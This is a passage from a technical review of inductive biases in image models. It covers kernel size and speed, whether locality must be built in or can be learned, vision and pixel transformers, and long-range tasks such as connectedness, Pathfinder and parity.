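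Chen and colleagues then reduced the number of weights in another way, by sharing them outside the kernel's centre. Each of the central 5×5 positions has its own weight. Further out, one weight covers a block of positions, and the blocks double in width with each step outward. This removes over 90% of the weights, and they reported improvements up to a kernel size of 101×101. Because the network first shrinks the image by a factor of four, a kernel of that size spans about 400 pixels of the original image. Fine detail was vital at the centre of the kernel but not at its edges, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues found much the same in denoising.

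More recent work uses moderate kernel sizes. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 kernels, which it describes as optimal for 224×224 images. The combination is meant to widen the effective receptive field while keeping its bell shape, so that nearby pixels still count most. An earlier network, UniRepLKNet, uses 13×13 kernels, chosen as a good balance between performance and computation.

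The main drawback of large kernels is that they are slow, because a processor has to collect scattered values from memory for every output. In *WBMM*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that going from 5×5 to 13×13 kernels reduced the speed of depthwise convolutions in standard software by 71–78%, and going to 27×27 reduced it by 92–94%. Ding and colleagues had written specialised code that made a 31×31 layer about seven times faster on 64×64 feature maps. But Song and colleagues found that such code can slow convolutions down on larger maps. On 224×224 maps, a 13×13 kernel with the specialised code was 89% slower than an ordinary 5×5 kernel.

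Their alternative divides the feature map into separate windows and combines each position in a window with all the others, using weights that depend only on the offset between them. The processor can then read each window as one block. With 14×14 windows, this ran faster than a 5×5 depthwise convolution while covering 7.8 times the area. Networks built this way trained 1.31 to 1.88 times as fast as the large-kernel networks they were compared with, at similar or better accuracy on ImageNet and on two benchmarks for locating objects and labelling scenes. The windows don't overlap, so the design still relies on 3×3 convolutions to carry information between them.

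## Whether the bias must be built in or can be learned

Locality is a hard constraint in a convolutional layer, which cannot give weight to a pixel outside its window, whatever the training images contain. A network without this constraint may still end up with local weights because of their initial values, a penalty during training, or the images themselves. Locality is then a soft constraint that enough contrary training data can override.

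### Scrambling every image in the same way

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained networks on images for which the constraint built into convolution is wrong. Ivan applied the same random permutation of pixel positions to every training and test image. The convolutional network closely followed the sixteen-layer design of Simonyan and Zisserman, and the fully connected network consisted of only the convolutional network's last layers.

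| Images | Convolutional, intact | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, intact | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Scrambling the pixels barely affected the fully connected network, which treats all pixel orders alike. Deza and colleagues found the same in similar experiments. In the convolutional network, scrambling makes the small windows useless. It also defeats weight sharing, because the offset between two former neighbours now varies across the image, so a kernel that compares a pixel with its old neighbour in one position compares unrelated pixels everywhere else. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much of the loss in performance comes from the small windows and how much from weight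 sharing.

On scrambled CIFAR-10 photographs, the convolutional network still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing. It made similar mistakes on intact and scrambled photographs, confusing cats and dogs most often in both cases. Its last layers are fully connected, and scrambling does not remove the differences between classes.

Ivan also replaced the stack of convolutional layers with two layers of 4×4 kernels with gaps between the pixels they read. This raised accuracy on scrambled photographs to 62%, which Ivan attributes to the wider kernels capturing long-range correlations. That explanation is doubtful, because a random permutation spreads former neighbours evenly over the image, so a kernel with gaps is no more likely to cover them than a compact kernel with as many weights. Accuracy may have risen instead because the new network was much shallower.

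### Removing the constraint partway through training

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, lifted the constraint during training, using the fact that a fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one exactly. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data and saved copies along the way. Then they converted each copy into its fully connected equivalent and trained it for another 100 passes with every weight free to change.

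The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy, and an ordinary fully connected network of the same size as the converted ones reached 55 to 57.5%. When d'Ascoli and colleagues converted a convolutional network to a fully connected one before any training, it reached about 62.5%. Its initial weights were random, but they were zero outside small windows and repeated across positions, so this starting point alone raised accuracy by at least five percentage points. Converting after about 20 training passes gave the highest accuracy, above that of the convolutional network. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the constraint helps mainly early on, by leading training to good solutions that an ordinary fully connected network never finds.

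They measured how far the freed networks moved from locality with the ratio

$$\delta=\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{outside}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all weights and $\theta_{\text{outside}}$ contains those outside the original windows. The ratio never exceeded 8% in the converted networks, compared with about 97% in the ordinary one. Much of this contrast comes from the starting points, because the outside weights began at zero in one case and at random values in the other.

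The outside weights were useless for classification on their own, but together with the local weights they could raise accuracy considerably. In the first layer, they had formed faint silhouettes of whole objects. Once freed from the locality constraint, the network kept its local filters and added a rough comparison with learned shapes, which no small window can make.

### Local connections from a penalty on weights

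The networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues got their windows from a convolutional network. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) tried to get networks to learn local connections without building any in. Neyshabur first measured how much weight sharing and locality each contribute to accuracy. The experiment used a deep convolutional network with eight layers of 3×3 kernels and a shallow one with a single layer of 9×9 kernels, and removed weight sharing and then locality from each. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the data.

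| | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 89.8% | 86.1% | 63.6% |
| Shallow | 87.1% | 85.9% | 78.6% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by about 4 points in the deep network and 1 in the shallow one. Removing locality as well lowered it by another 22 and 7 points. In the patch task of Lahoti and colleagues, by contrast, weight sharing and locality reduced the number of training examples needed by about the same amount. The difference may be partly because Neyshabur trained on altered copies of the images. A shifted copy has the same pattern in a new place, so a locally connected network can learn from it some of what weight sharing would have built in.

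Neyshabur then trained the shallow fully connected network with a method that removes connections. Each step changes the weights by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\nabla f(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big)$$

where $f$ is the training error, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. It then sets every weight smaller than $\beta\lambda$ to zero, with $\beta=50$ in the best version. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero at a constant rate, so a connection survives only if the data keep pulling on it. Nothing in the rule refers to the position of a pixel.

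Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the locally connected network's 85.9%. With the penalty, a first-layer unit's surviving connections lay close together in the image. Without it, the filters covered the whole image, although nearby weights had similar values.

Within each neighbourhood, the surviving weights were spaced apart. Neyshabur suggests that adjacent pixels add little new information, so spacing the weights lets the network cover a wider area with few of them. If so, the strong correlation between adjacent pixels explains the spacing, but something else must explain why the weights stayed in the same neighbourhood.

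The idea behind the penalty comes from a bound on the gap between the error on new images and on training images. Leaving out a small term, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{kb+|d|}{2m}}$$

where $k$ is the number of different nonzero weights, $b$ the bits per weight, $m$ the number of training images, and $|d|$ the bits needed to record which connection uses which weight. Weight sharing lowers $k$, but an arbitrary pattern of sharing takes many bits to describe, so sharing helps only if its pattern is simple, as in a convolution. As a guarantee the bound is empty here. With 50,000 images it says something only for networks with fewer than about 6,000 weights of 16 bits, and these networks have far more.

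Neyshabur points out that this method, unlike convolution, works equally well for any fixed order of the pixels. That is true only if the pixels are scrambled after the images are altered. Shifting or rotating an image requires knowing which pixels are neighbours, so the altered copies may have supplied some of the locality that the network appeared to learn.

### Which images produce local filters

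Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found artificial images from which an ordinary fully connected network learns local filters without a penalty or altered copies. They drew Gaussian images $z$ of 28×28 pixels with the same statistics everywhere, and passed each pixel through a function $\psi$ that levels off at both ends:

$$x_{ij}=\frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)}$$

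The constant $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. A small $g$ leaves the images nearly Gaussian and blurry, while a large $g$ drives most pixels to one of two values and creates sharp edges. The task was to distinguish images with a short correlation length from images with a correlation length twice as long.

A network with 100 hidden units reached over 98% accuracy. About half of its units had developed filters confined to a small region, and the rest had wave-like filters spread over the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured how localized a filter was with the ratio $\sum_i w_i^4/(\sum_i w_i^2)^2$, which is 1 if the filter has a single nonzero weight and $1/D$ if all $D$ weights have equal magnitude. In further experiments, the local filters together covered the whole input and strongly resembled the kernels of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

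Then they trained the network on Gaussian images with exactly the same covariance. It did only slightly worse at the task but developed no local filters. Pixel correlations, including their decline with distance, were identical in the two experiments, so in this setting they cannot be what makes filters local.

A simplified version with one unit explains the difference. The change in its weights $w$ has one part proportional to $Cw$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix, and another that depends on how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise covariances imply. The second part is zero for Gaussian images, leaving only the first. When the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, multiplying a wave by $C$ only changes its amplitude, so a few waves come to dominate the weights, and each of them covers the whole image.

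This differs from denoising, where Lukoianov and colleagues obtained local filters from the covariance alone. Each output of a denoiser belongs to a particular pixel, which fixes the centre of the filter. A class label has no position, and the covariance gives no reason to prefer one place over another.

Not every departure from Gaussian images has this effect. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, traced it to the excess kurtosis of single pixels,

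$$\kappa=\frac{\langle x^4\rangle}{\langle x^2\rangle^2}-3$$

for pixels with mean zero. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive if extreme values are more common, and −2 if every pixel is either +1 or −1. In their analysis, which assumes that distant pixels are nearly independent, a clearly negative value leads to local filters and a clearly positive one prevents them. Simulations with two families of artificial data agreed. They also prove that some strongly non-Gaussian distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, lead to waves.

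The woodland photographs of Ruderman and Bialek have more extreme values than a Gaussian, at least on a logarithmic scale, so their excess kurtosis is positive. By this criterion, training on them should not produce local filters. Image files with a fixed minimum and maximum brightness may behave differently, but the artificial images are not a reliable model of photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks do not become convolutional just by learning to classify real images.

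Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, found that repeatedly deleting a fully connected network's smallest weights and retraining the rest also yields local filters, again only when the inputs are non-Gaussian.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer drops the sliding window but keeps part of the bias. The standard version cuts an image of 224×224 pixels into 196 patches of 16×16. The same learned linear map turns each patch into a list of numbers, known as a token, and the network adds another list that marks the patch's position. In each layer, every token $i$ produces a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$, both of length $d$, and the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

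$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

The layer updates token $i$ with a sum of information from all tokens $j$, weighted by $A_{ij}$. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Unlike a kernel's weights, the weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the image, and information can pass between any two patches from the first layer. But the 256 pixels of a patch always enter together as one token, and all patches share the same linear map.

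Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 and compared it with convolutional ResNets. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that the ResNets did better when trained on smaller datasets and the transformers on larger ones. Hybrids, which fed a convolutional network's output into a transformer, beat the pure transformer on small datasets. According to *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026), that advantage vanished with more data, and the transformer was still improving at 300 million images.

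Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive biases". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) qualifies this in two ways. ResNets reached accuracy similar to the transformers' once researchers trained them with modern methods, so part of the gap came from the training. And DeiT, a transformer trained soon afterwards on only ImageNet's 1.2 million images, learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

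### When attention becomes local

Trained transformers often contain heads that attend mostly to nearby patches. Researchers measure this with the mean attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by $A_{ij}$. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) summarises earlier findings by Raghu and colleagues. Transformers trained on 300 million images had local heads in their early layers. Large ones trained on ImageNet alone did not, though a smaller one did to some degree. Whether local heads develop seems to depend on the amount of data relative to the size of the model.

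Santiago Toledo and Martínez kept the data fixed and changed the training. They trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using an 8×8 grid of patches. On CIFAR-100, switching from a basic to a modern training method reduced the smallest attention distance of any early head from 0.316 to 0.008 of the image diagonal. The only ingredient that mattered was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels to match. The smallest distance was at most 0.024 with CutMix and at least 0.21 without it, whatever else they included.

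On this grid, a head that gives equal weight to all patches has a distance of about 0.42, and one that averages a 3×3 block of patches has a distance of about 0.11. A value of 0.008 means the head puts at least 92% of its weight on the patch itself. Such a head is more like a 1×1 kernel, which combines nothing across positions, than a 3×3 kernel.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the network to classify from part of an image. It also makes distant patches less reliable, since they may come from a different picture. On either explanation, training on the same photographs produced local or non-local attention heads depending on how it tied regions to labels.

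### One token for every pixel

Patches still group neighbouring pixels. Nguyen and colleagues removed this grouping by making every pixel a token, with a position embedding that starts out random. The network then has no built-in information about the grid, and applying the same shuffle to the pixels of every image would not affect its training. They compared this network with transformers of the same size that read 2×2 patches.

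| Data and model size | 2×2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Using single pixels as tokens also lowered errors in estimating depth from indoor photographs. In the image-generation test, each token was a single position in a compressed version of the picture. Each position already summarises a small region, so that test is weaker evidence about single pixels.

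The gains required much more computation. Even with ImageNet images of only 28×28 pixels, the pixel transformer had four times as many tokens, so each head compared sixteen times as many pairs. At 224×224 pixels, it would have 50,176 tokens and 2.5 billion pairs, about 65,000 times as many pairs as with 16×16 patches. Nguyen and colleagues regard the pixel transformer as a way to investigate locality, not as a practical design. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from dropping locality or from the extra computation, and its baseline is another transformer, not a convolutional network.

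Scrambling an image's pixels hurts the accuracy of a standard transformer with 16×16 patches. Nguyen and colleagues swapped pairs of pixels, using the same swaps for every ImageNet picture. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.5% when about 80% of the pixels were out of place, which left about 50 pixels per patch in their original positions. It fell to 57.6% when nearly all were displaced, which left fewer than one per patch. Leaving out the position markers lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that scrambling is so harmful because it also undermines weight sharing, since the same linear map must be applied to patches that have nothing in common. The pixel transformer avoids this problem because a single pixel has no internal arrangement to scramble.

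In the early layers, the pixel transformer's attention was more concentrated on small groups of pixels than the 2×2 version's. But in the first layer, these groups were often far from the pixel being processed. Attention can therefore be concentrated without being local like a convolution, whose window always surrounds its own position.

They normally shrank the images by blending neighbouring pixels, which makes the result smooth. When they copied single pixels instead in one check, the 2×2 version dropped from 75.7% to 70.5%, but the pixel version only dropped from 76.1% to 75.6%. Handling four pixels as one token seems to do little harm as long as the pixels are alike.

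Although the pixel transformer's architecture does not encode the image grid, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on ImageNet with cropping, CutMix and other alterations that depend on which pixels are neighbours. They also trained it for 2,400 passes through CIFAR-100 to make up for that dataset's small size. Their results show that a good image classifier does not need locality built into its architecture, but they do not show that it can learn locality from the photographs alone.

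### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, tested the effect of patch size on ImageNet, down to single pixels. They used a vision transformer on small images and Adventurer, a network whose computation grows linearly with the number of tokens, on full-size ones.

| Patch width in pixels | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 64×64 images | 68.2% | 76.9% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
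| Adventurer, 224×224 images | 82.6% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that patches are a compromise made because computing power is limited. Most of the improvement, however, comes from making large patches smaller. The final step, from 2×2 patches to single pixels, quadruples the number of tokens but adds only 0.5 points in one case and 0.1 in the other.

The most closely matched recent comparison of convolution and attention comes from medical imaging. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports on networks of both kinds that learned from three-dimensional scans by filling in hidden parts, with the same batch size, number of training steps and input size. Enlarging the transformer improved its results substantially, while enlarging the convolutional network helped consistently only on two detection tasks. The two had complementary strengths on local and global tasks, so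 the project kept a smaller convolutional network of 102 million parameters alongside a larger transformer. The transformer read the scans in blocks of 8×8×8 points, so both networks had some locality built in.

A built-in preference still helps when data is limited. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) describes VIOLIN, a method that adds information about spatial layout to a transformer. VIOLIN brought only marginal gains to larger models trained on all of ImageNet, but it helped substantially when models had to adapt to a new task with limited data, even models with hundreds of millions of parameters. The benefit therefore depends more on the amount of data than on the size of the model.

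A convolutional network can also pass on its bias by serving as a teacher for another model. In *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026), transformers trained on little data with such a teacher developed broader attention, comparable to that of transformers trained on large datasets. They must have learned more than to use small windows, since that alone should have narrowed their attention.

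### A substitute for data or a property of images

One reading of these results is that convolution makes up for a lack of data and becomes unnecessary when data is plentiful. Another is that locality is a property of images that every good model ends up using. The two readings are partly compatible, because a network can learn locality from examples only if the images and labels favour it.

The two readings differ over what a large model should look like inside, and the second goes too far on this point. The vision transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues had some heads with long-range connections even in their lowest layers. The freed networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues used silhouettes of whole objects. In the CutMix experiment, the locality of the heads changed even though the photographs stayed the same. A more defensible claim is that common image tasks reward some local features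 early on, and that models with enough data find them alongside others.

The first reading fits the comparisons at scale better, but it understates how much the successful transformers start with. Patches, altered copies and convolutional teachers all provide information about the pixel grid. Le Roux and colleagues recovered the layout of small images from the correlations in a few thousand examples, so a model should in principle be able to learn it from raw pixels. One could test this directly by scrambling the pixels before making any altered copies, then training a large pixel transformer on the result. In Ivan's experiment, which used no altered copies, the fully connected network reached 59.3% on CIFAR-10, almost 30 points below the convolutional network on intact images. It is unknown how much of that gap a pixel transformer would close under the same conditions, or how many images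 it would need.

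## Tasks whose answer depends on long-range structure

Some questions about a picture can't be answered by adding up local features. The oldest example in the literature is whether a figure is in one piece.

### Why a sum of local detectors cannot settle connectedness

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied machines made of detectors, each of which reads a region of limited diameter and can compute any function of it. The machine takes a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that no such machine can distinguish connected figures from disconnected ones on a large enough grid.

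A figure made of three long horizontal bars, one above the other, shows why. At each end, a short vertical link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is. The figure is in one piece only if one link goes up and the other down.

Make the bars so long that no detector can read both ends. The sum then splits into a part $a$ that depends on the left link, a part $b$ that depends on the right link, and a constant:

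$$S(\text{left},\text{right})=a(\text{left})+b(\text{right})+c$$

It follows that

$$S(\text{up},\text{up})+S(\text{down},\text{down})=S(\text{up},\text{down})+S(\text{down},\text{up})$$

Both figures on the right are connected, so their sums must total more than $2\theta$. Both figures on the left are disconnected, so theirs must total at most $2\theta$. No choice of weights can satisfy both requirements.

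BagNets have this form, since they average the evidence from separate patches, so the proof applies to them however complicated their patch features are. It does not apply to a deep convolutional network, where a later unit can take input from the detectors for both links and compute whether they differ before the final sum. That unit has a large receptive field even though each kernel is small.

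Small kernels can even decide connectedness in general if the network applies them often enough. Let $x(i)$ be 1 for pixels on the figure and 0 elsewhere, mark one pixel of the figure, and repeat

$$h_{t+1}(i)=x(i)\,\max_{j\,\in\,3\times3\text{ around }i}h_t(j)$$

until the mark $h$ stops spreading. The figure is connected if the mark has reached all of it. The number of steps depends on the length of the path, not on the width of the image. A thin line that winds back and forth across a 224×224 image can be about 25,000 pixels long, although 112 layers of 3×3 kernels are enough for the receptive field to span the image. A network can therefore have all the reach it needs and still have too few steps for this procedure.

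### Are two dots on the same curve?

*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced Pathfinder, a test of whether a model can tell if two small circles mark the ends of the same curve. Each 150×150-pixel image contains the two circles, two dashed curves and several shorter curves as distractors. In a positive example the circles sit at the two ends of one curve, while in a negative example each curve has a circle at one of its ends. A small window around either circle looks much the same in both cases, so the evidence is synergistic, meaning that the answer depends on combining parts of the image that reveal little separately. The test has three versions, with curves of 6, 9 and 14 dashes and 900,000 training images each. The number of possible curves grows exponentially with the number of dashes, so memorising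 their shapes soon becomes impractical.

Linsley and colleagues first tried networks with one, three or five convolutional layers between a standard input and output stage. The kernels measured 10×10, 15×15 or 20×20 pixels, and networks with larger kernels had fewer of them to keep the number of parameters equal. Networks with one layer did no better than chance on curves of 9 or 14 dashes. Three layers were enough for 9 dashes, except with the smallest kernels. Only the network with five layers and the largest kernels came close to solving the 14-dash version, and it learned slowly. Neither kernels with gaps nor a layer that relates distant positions directly made a noticeable difference.

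Larger kernels and more layers both helped, as one would expect if the networks' receptive fields were too small, but receptive field size cannot fully explain the results. Of three ResNets, only the one with 152 layers solved the test, although even the standard 18-layer version has a theoretical receptive field of 435 pixels, almost three times the width of the image. Three networks designed to label every pixel also did well on all three versions of the test. They were built on Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network, whose kernels are all 3×3.

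The solution with the fewest parameters was a recurrent layer, which applies the same weights repeatedly to its own output. Linsley and colleagues used a single such layer with 15×15 kernels, called the hGRU. The 152-layer ResNet had nearly 1,000 times as many parameters. The hGRU's accuracy hardly fell as the curves grew longer, but it needed 4 rounds of processing for 6 dashes, 6 rounds for 9 dashes and 8 rounds for 14 dashes. A mark spreading along the curve would also need more rounds for longer curves, although the procedure the hGRU learned is more complicated.

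In a later experiment by the same group, *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019) gave every network only 60,000 images, a tenth of which they held back for evaluation. The 50-layer ResNet, which had failed with 900,000 images, now solved all three path lengths. Counting repeats, it saw fewer images than before, 2.6 million over 48 passes compared with 3.6 million. But this time Kim and colleagues tried four learning rates, with five random starting points each, and reported the best run. The earlier failure therefore probably came from the training settings rather than from the network's kernels or depth.

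Other failures in the experiment have different causes. The U-Net, one of the pixel-labelling networks, handled the long curves when trained on 900,000 images but did poorly with the smaller set, which suggests that it lacked data. The 18-layer ResNet also did poorly. Widening it until it had about as many parameters as the 50-layer one helped, but it remained far behind, so the problem was mostly its lack of depth.

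Kim and colleagues also replaced the curves with two overlapping letters and asked whether both markers were on the same letter. Separating the letters requires some idea of what letters look like, whereas a curve can be followed by finding one dash after another. The ranking of the ResNets reversed, with the 18-layer version succeeding and the two deeper ones failing, apparently because they overfitted. Training on four times as many images fixed the problem for the 50-layer version but not the 152-layer one. A network with recurrent connections only within its layers solved the curves and failed on the letters. One with feedback from higher to lower layers did the opposite, and a network with both kinds of connection solved both tasks.

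### The same puzzle as a row of pixels

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) includes a harder version of the Pathfinder task for testing transformers. It shrinks the images to 32×32 pixels and presents each one as a row of 1,024 values, with no information about which pixels were above or below each other. Path-X does the same with 128×128 images, giving rows of 16,384 values.

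A standard transformer reached 71.4% on the short version, and ten variants designed to save computation scored between 66.6% and 77.1%. On Path-X, all eleven models scored at chance. Small windows cannot explain this failure, because the standard transformer did not use them.

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, changed only the training. Before showing the transformer any labels, they hid half of the pixels in the task's own training images and trained it to fill them in. A label supplies one yes-or-no answer per image, while this exercise supplies hundreds of pixel values, most of which depend on finding the right neighbours. They also tested S4, a state-space model, which reads the row in order and keeps a running summary $h$ of what it has read:

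$$h_n=Ah_{n-1}+Bu_n,\qquad y_n=Ch_n=\sum_{k\ge0}CA^kB\;u_{n-k}$$

Here $u_n$ is the current pixel and $y_n$ the output. The sum on the right is a convolution with a kernel as long as the row. A few parameters determine its weights $CA^kB$, which usually shrink with distance. S4 can therefore use pixels at any distance along the row, but it usually gives nearby ones more weight.

In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) skipped the filling-in stage on this task. Instead, they trained on the benchmark's easy and intermediate images as well as the hard ones researchers normally use, and made fewer passes through the larger set.

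| Network | Training | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Tay and colleagues) | labels only | 71.4% | chance |
| Transformer of the same size (Amos and colleagues) | filling in pixels, then labels | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Larger transformer (Amos and colleagues) | labels only | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| Larger transformer (Amos and colleagues) | filling in pixels, then labels | 94.2% | 93.0% |
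| S4 (Amos and colleagues) | labels only | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| S4 (Amos and colleagues) | filling in pixels, then labels | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| Transformer (Miralles-González and colleagues) | labels, with easier images added | 96.3% | not tested |
| Free long convolution (Miralles-González and colleagues) | labels, with easier images added | 97.3% | not tested |

The larger transformer scored well above chance on Path-X even without the filling-in stage, perhaps because it also had a better way of marking relative positions. On 256×256 images, S4's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 87.1% when it was first trained to fill in missing pixels.

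Without the easier images, the transformer of Miralles-González and colleagues reached only 67.1%. They suggest that a network finds the signal faster on short paths. This fits Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's account, in which a network needs weak clues during training before it can learn the full rule. The convolution in the last row can give any weight to any distance. It lacks S4's parameter efficiency and preference for nearby values, so with suitable training data the network needs neither.

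One experiment links poor accuracy on Pathfinder to limited reach. Miralles-González and colleagues flattened the images into sequences of pixels and trained six-layer convolutional networks on them, varying the kernel length. In these sequences, a pixel's vertical neighbour is 32 places away. Six layers of kernels of length 31 reach 90 places in each direction, which is less than three rows of the original image, and accuracy was 51.2%, about the same as guessing. With kernels of length 61, the network reached between five and six rows and scored 72.3%. On the benchmark's text tasks, kernels of length 5 came within about 2% of the best published accuracy. Short-range patterns therefore help on much of this "long-range" benchmark, and they help least on Pathfinder.

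A preference for nearby pixels can still help with tracing, because the next dash of a curve is always close to the last. In *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) improved transformers on the benchmark by building smoothness and locality into the attention mechanism. But the preference can be too strong. In *WaveSSM* (2026), a family of state-space models with strong locality beat S4 on four of the six tasks, but some versions failed to scale to Pathfinder and none could handle Path-X.

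The short version is still not trivial for more recent models. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) lists accuracies of 94.2% and 95.1% for two models that process every position by the same fixed rule, but only 62.6% to 69.3% for three whose rule changes with the input. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026), S4's accuracy rose from 85.3% with two layers to 96.7% with eight, with the same total number of parameters. The extra layers evidently help here, but depth made almost no difference on a document-matching task.

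Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also have trouble following lines. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) diagnoses their failures on a task in which the model follows a line from S to E and lists the coloured dots along it. The procedure is easy to describe, and the instructions Gemini 3 Flash generated for it include staying on the connected line and not crossing to adjacent ones.

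### A closed contour with a local giveaway

A task that seems to need the whole image can still have a local solution. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks can tell closed outlines from open ones. Each 256×256 image contained a main contour of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, surrounded by shorter open lines. They expected networks to find this difficult.

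A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these images reached 99.95% accuracy, while people scored 88.4%. To test whether the task required following the contour, Funke and colleagues trained a BagNet with 33×33-pixel patches, and it came close to 90%. The surrounding lines all had segments at least 32 pixels long, so a short segment with a loose end, which was visible within a single patch, almost always belonged to an open main contour.

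The ResNet probably did not rely on the same trick. When Funke and colleagues changed the surrounding lines so that they often had short segments too, the BagNet failed but the ResNet still did well. However, the ResNet had not learned a general concept of closedness. It still did well with extra segments and with moderately sized curved outlines, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different width or colour. Its receptive field and depth were the same in all these tests, so the more likely cause is the training set, in which every line was black and equally thick.

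### Same or different

Deciding whether two shapes are identical is also hard with small kernels, because a kernel always compares values at the same offsets, while the shapes can be any distance apart and in any direction. A network could instead learn a separate template for every shape, but even a 4×4 grid of black and white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns.

Funke and colleagues recount that in 2011 Fleuret and colleagues published 23 visual puzzles that people understand after a few examples. Two later studies found that convolutional networks did well on puzzles about spatial arrangement and poorly on those about whether shapes were the same. In one of these studies, the networks quickly failed as the images became more varied, but a version with an attention mechanism did not. The researchers concluded that recognising sameness probably requires some kind of feedback, such as attention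 or working memory.

Funke and colleagues dispute this, concluding from their own experiments that the puzzles might not require feedback. Attention worked, but its success doesn't show that it is the only remedy. Likewise, the success of recurrent networks on Pathfinder doesn't show that recurrence is necessary, since deep networks without it also solved the task.

### When reading the whole image does not help

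Parity is the easiest task for telling a failure of the learning method from a failure caused by a small window, because a network can fail at it even when it reads every pixel. *Provable limitations of deep learning*, by Abbe and Sandon, includes an experiment with pictures made of 13×13 squares, where each square is black with probability one half. The pictures are labelled by whether the number of black squares is even or odd. A fully connected network with three hidden layers learned all 1,000 training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones.

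The pictures contained enough information to work out which of the 169 squares count. A parity is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so slightly more than 169 examples are almost always enough, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

Gradient descent works differently. It compares the network's outputs, and those of slightly altered versions of the network, with the labels, and moves towards better agreement. To measure whether this can succeed, Abbe and Sandon draw two rules $F$ and $F'$ at random from the set of rules that the network might have to learn, and compute

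$$\mathrm{Pred}=\mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_X\,F(X)\,F'(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $X$ is a random input and each rule outputs +1 or −1. They call this quantity cross-predictability. Different parities of fair coin tosses are uncorrelated, so the inner average is zero unless $F$ and $F'$ are the same rule. The cross-predictability is then the chance of drawing the same rule twice. For parities of 3 squares out of 169, it is about 1 in 790,000. For parities of any subset of the squares, it is about 1 in $7\times10^{50}$, and whatever the network computes is almost certainly useless as a starting point.

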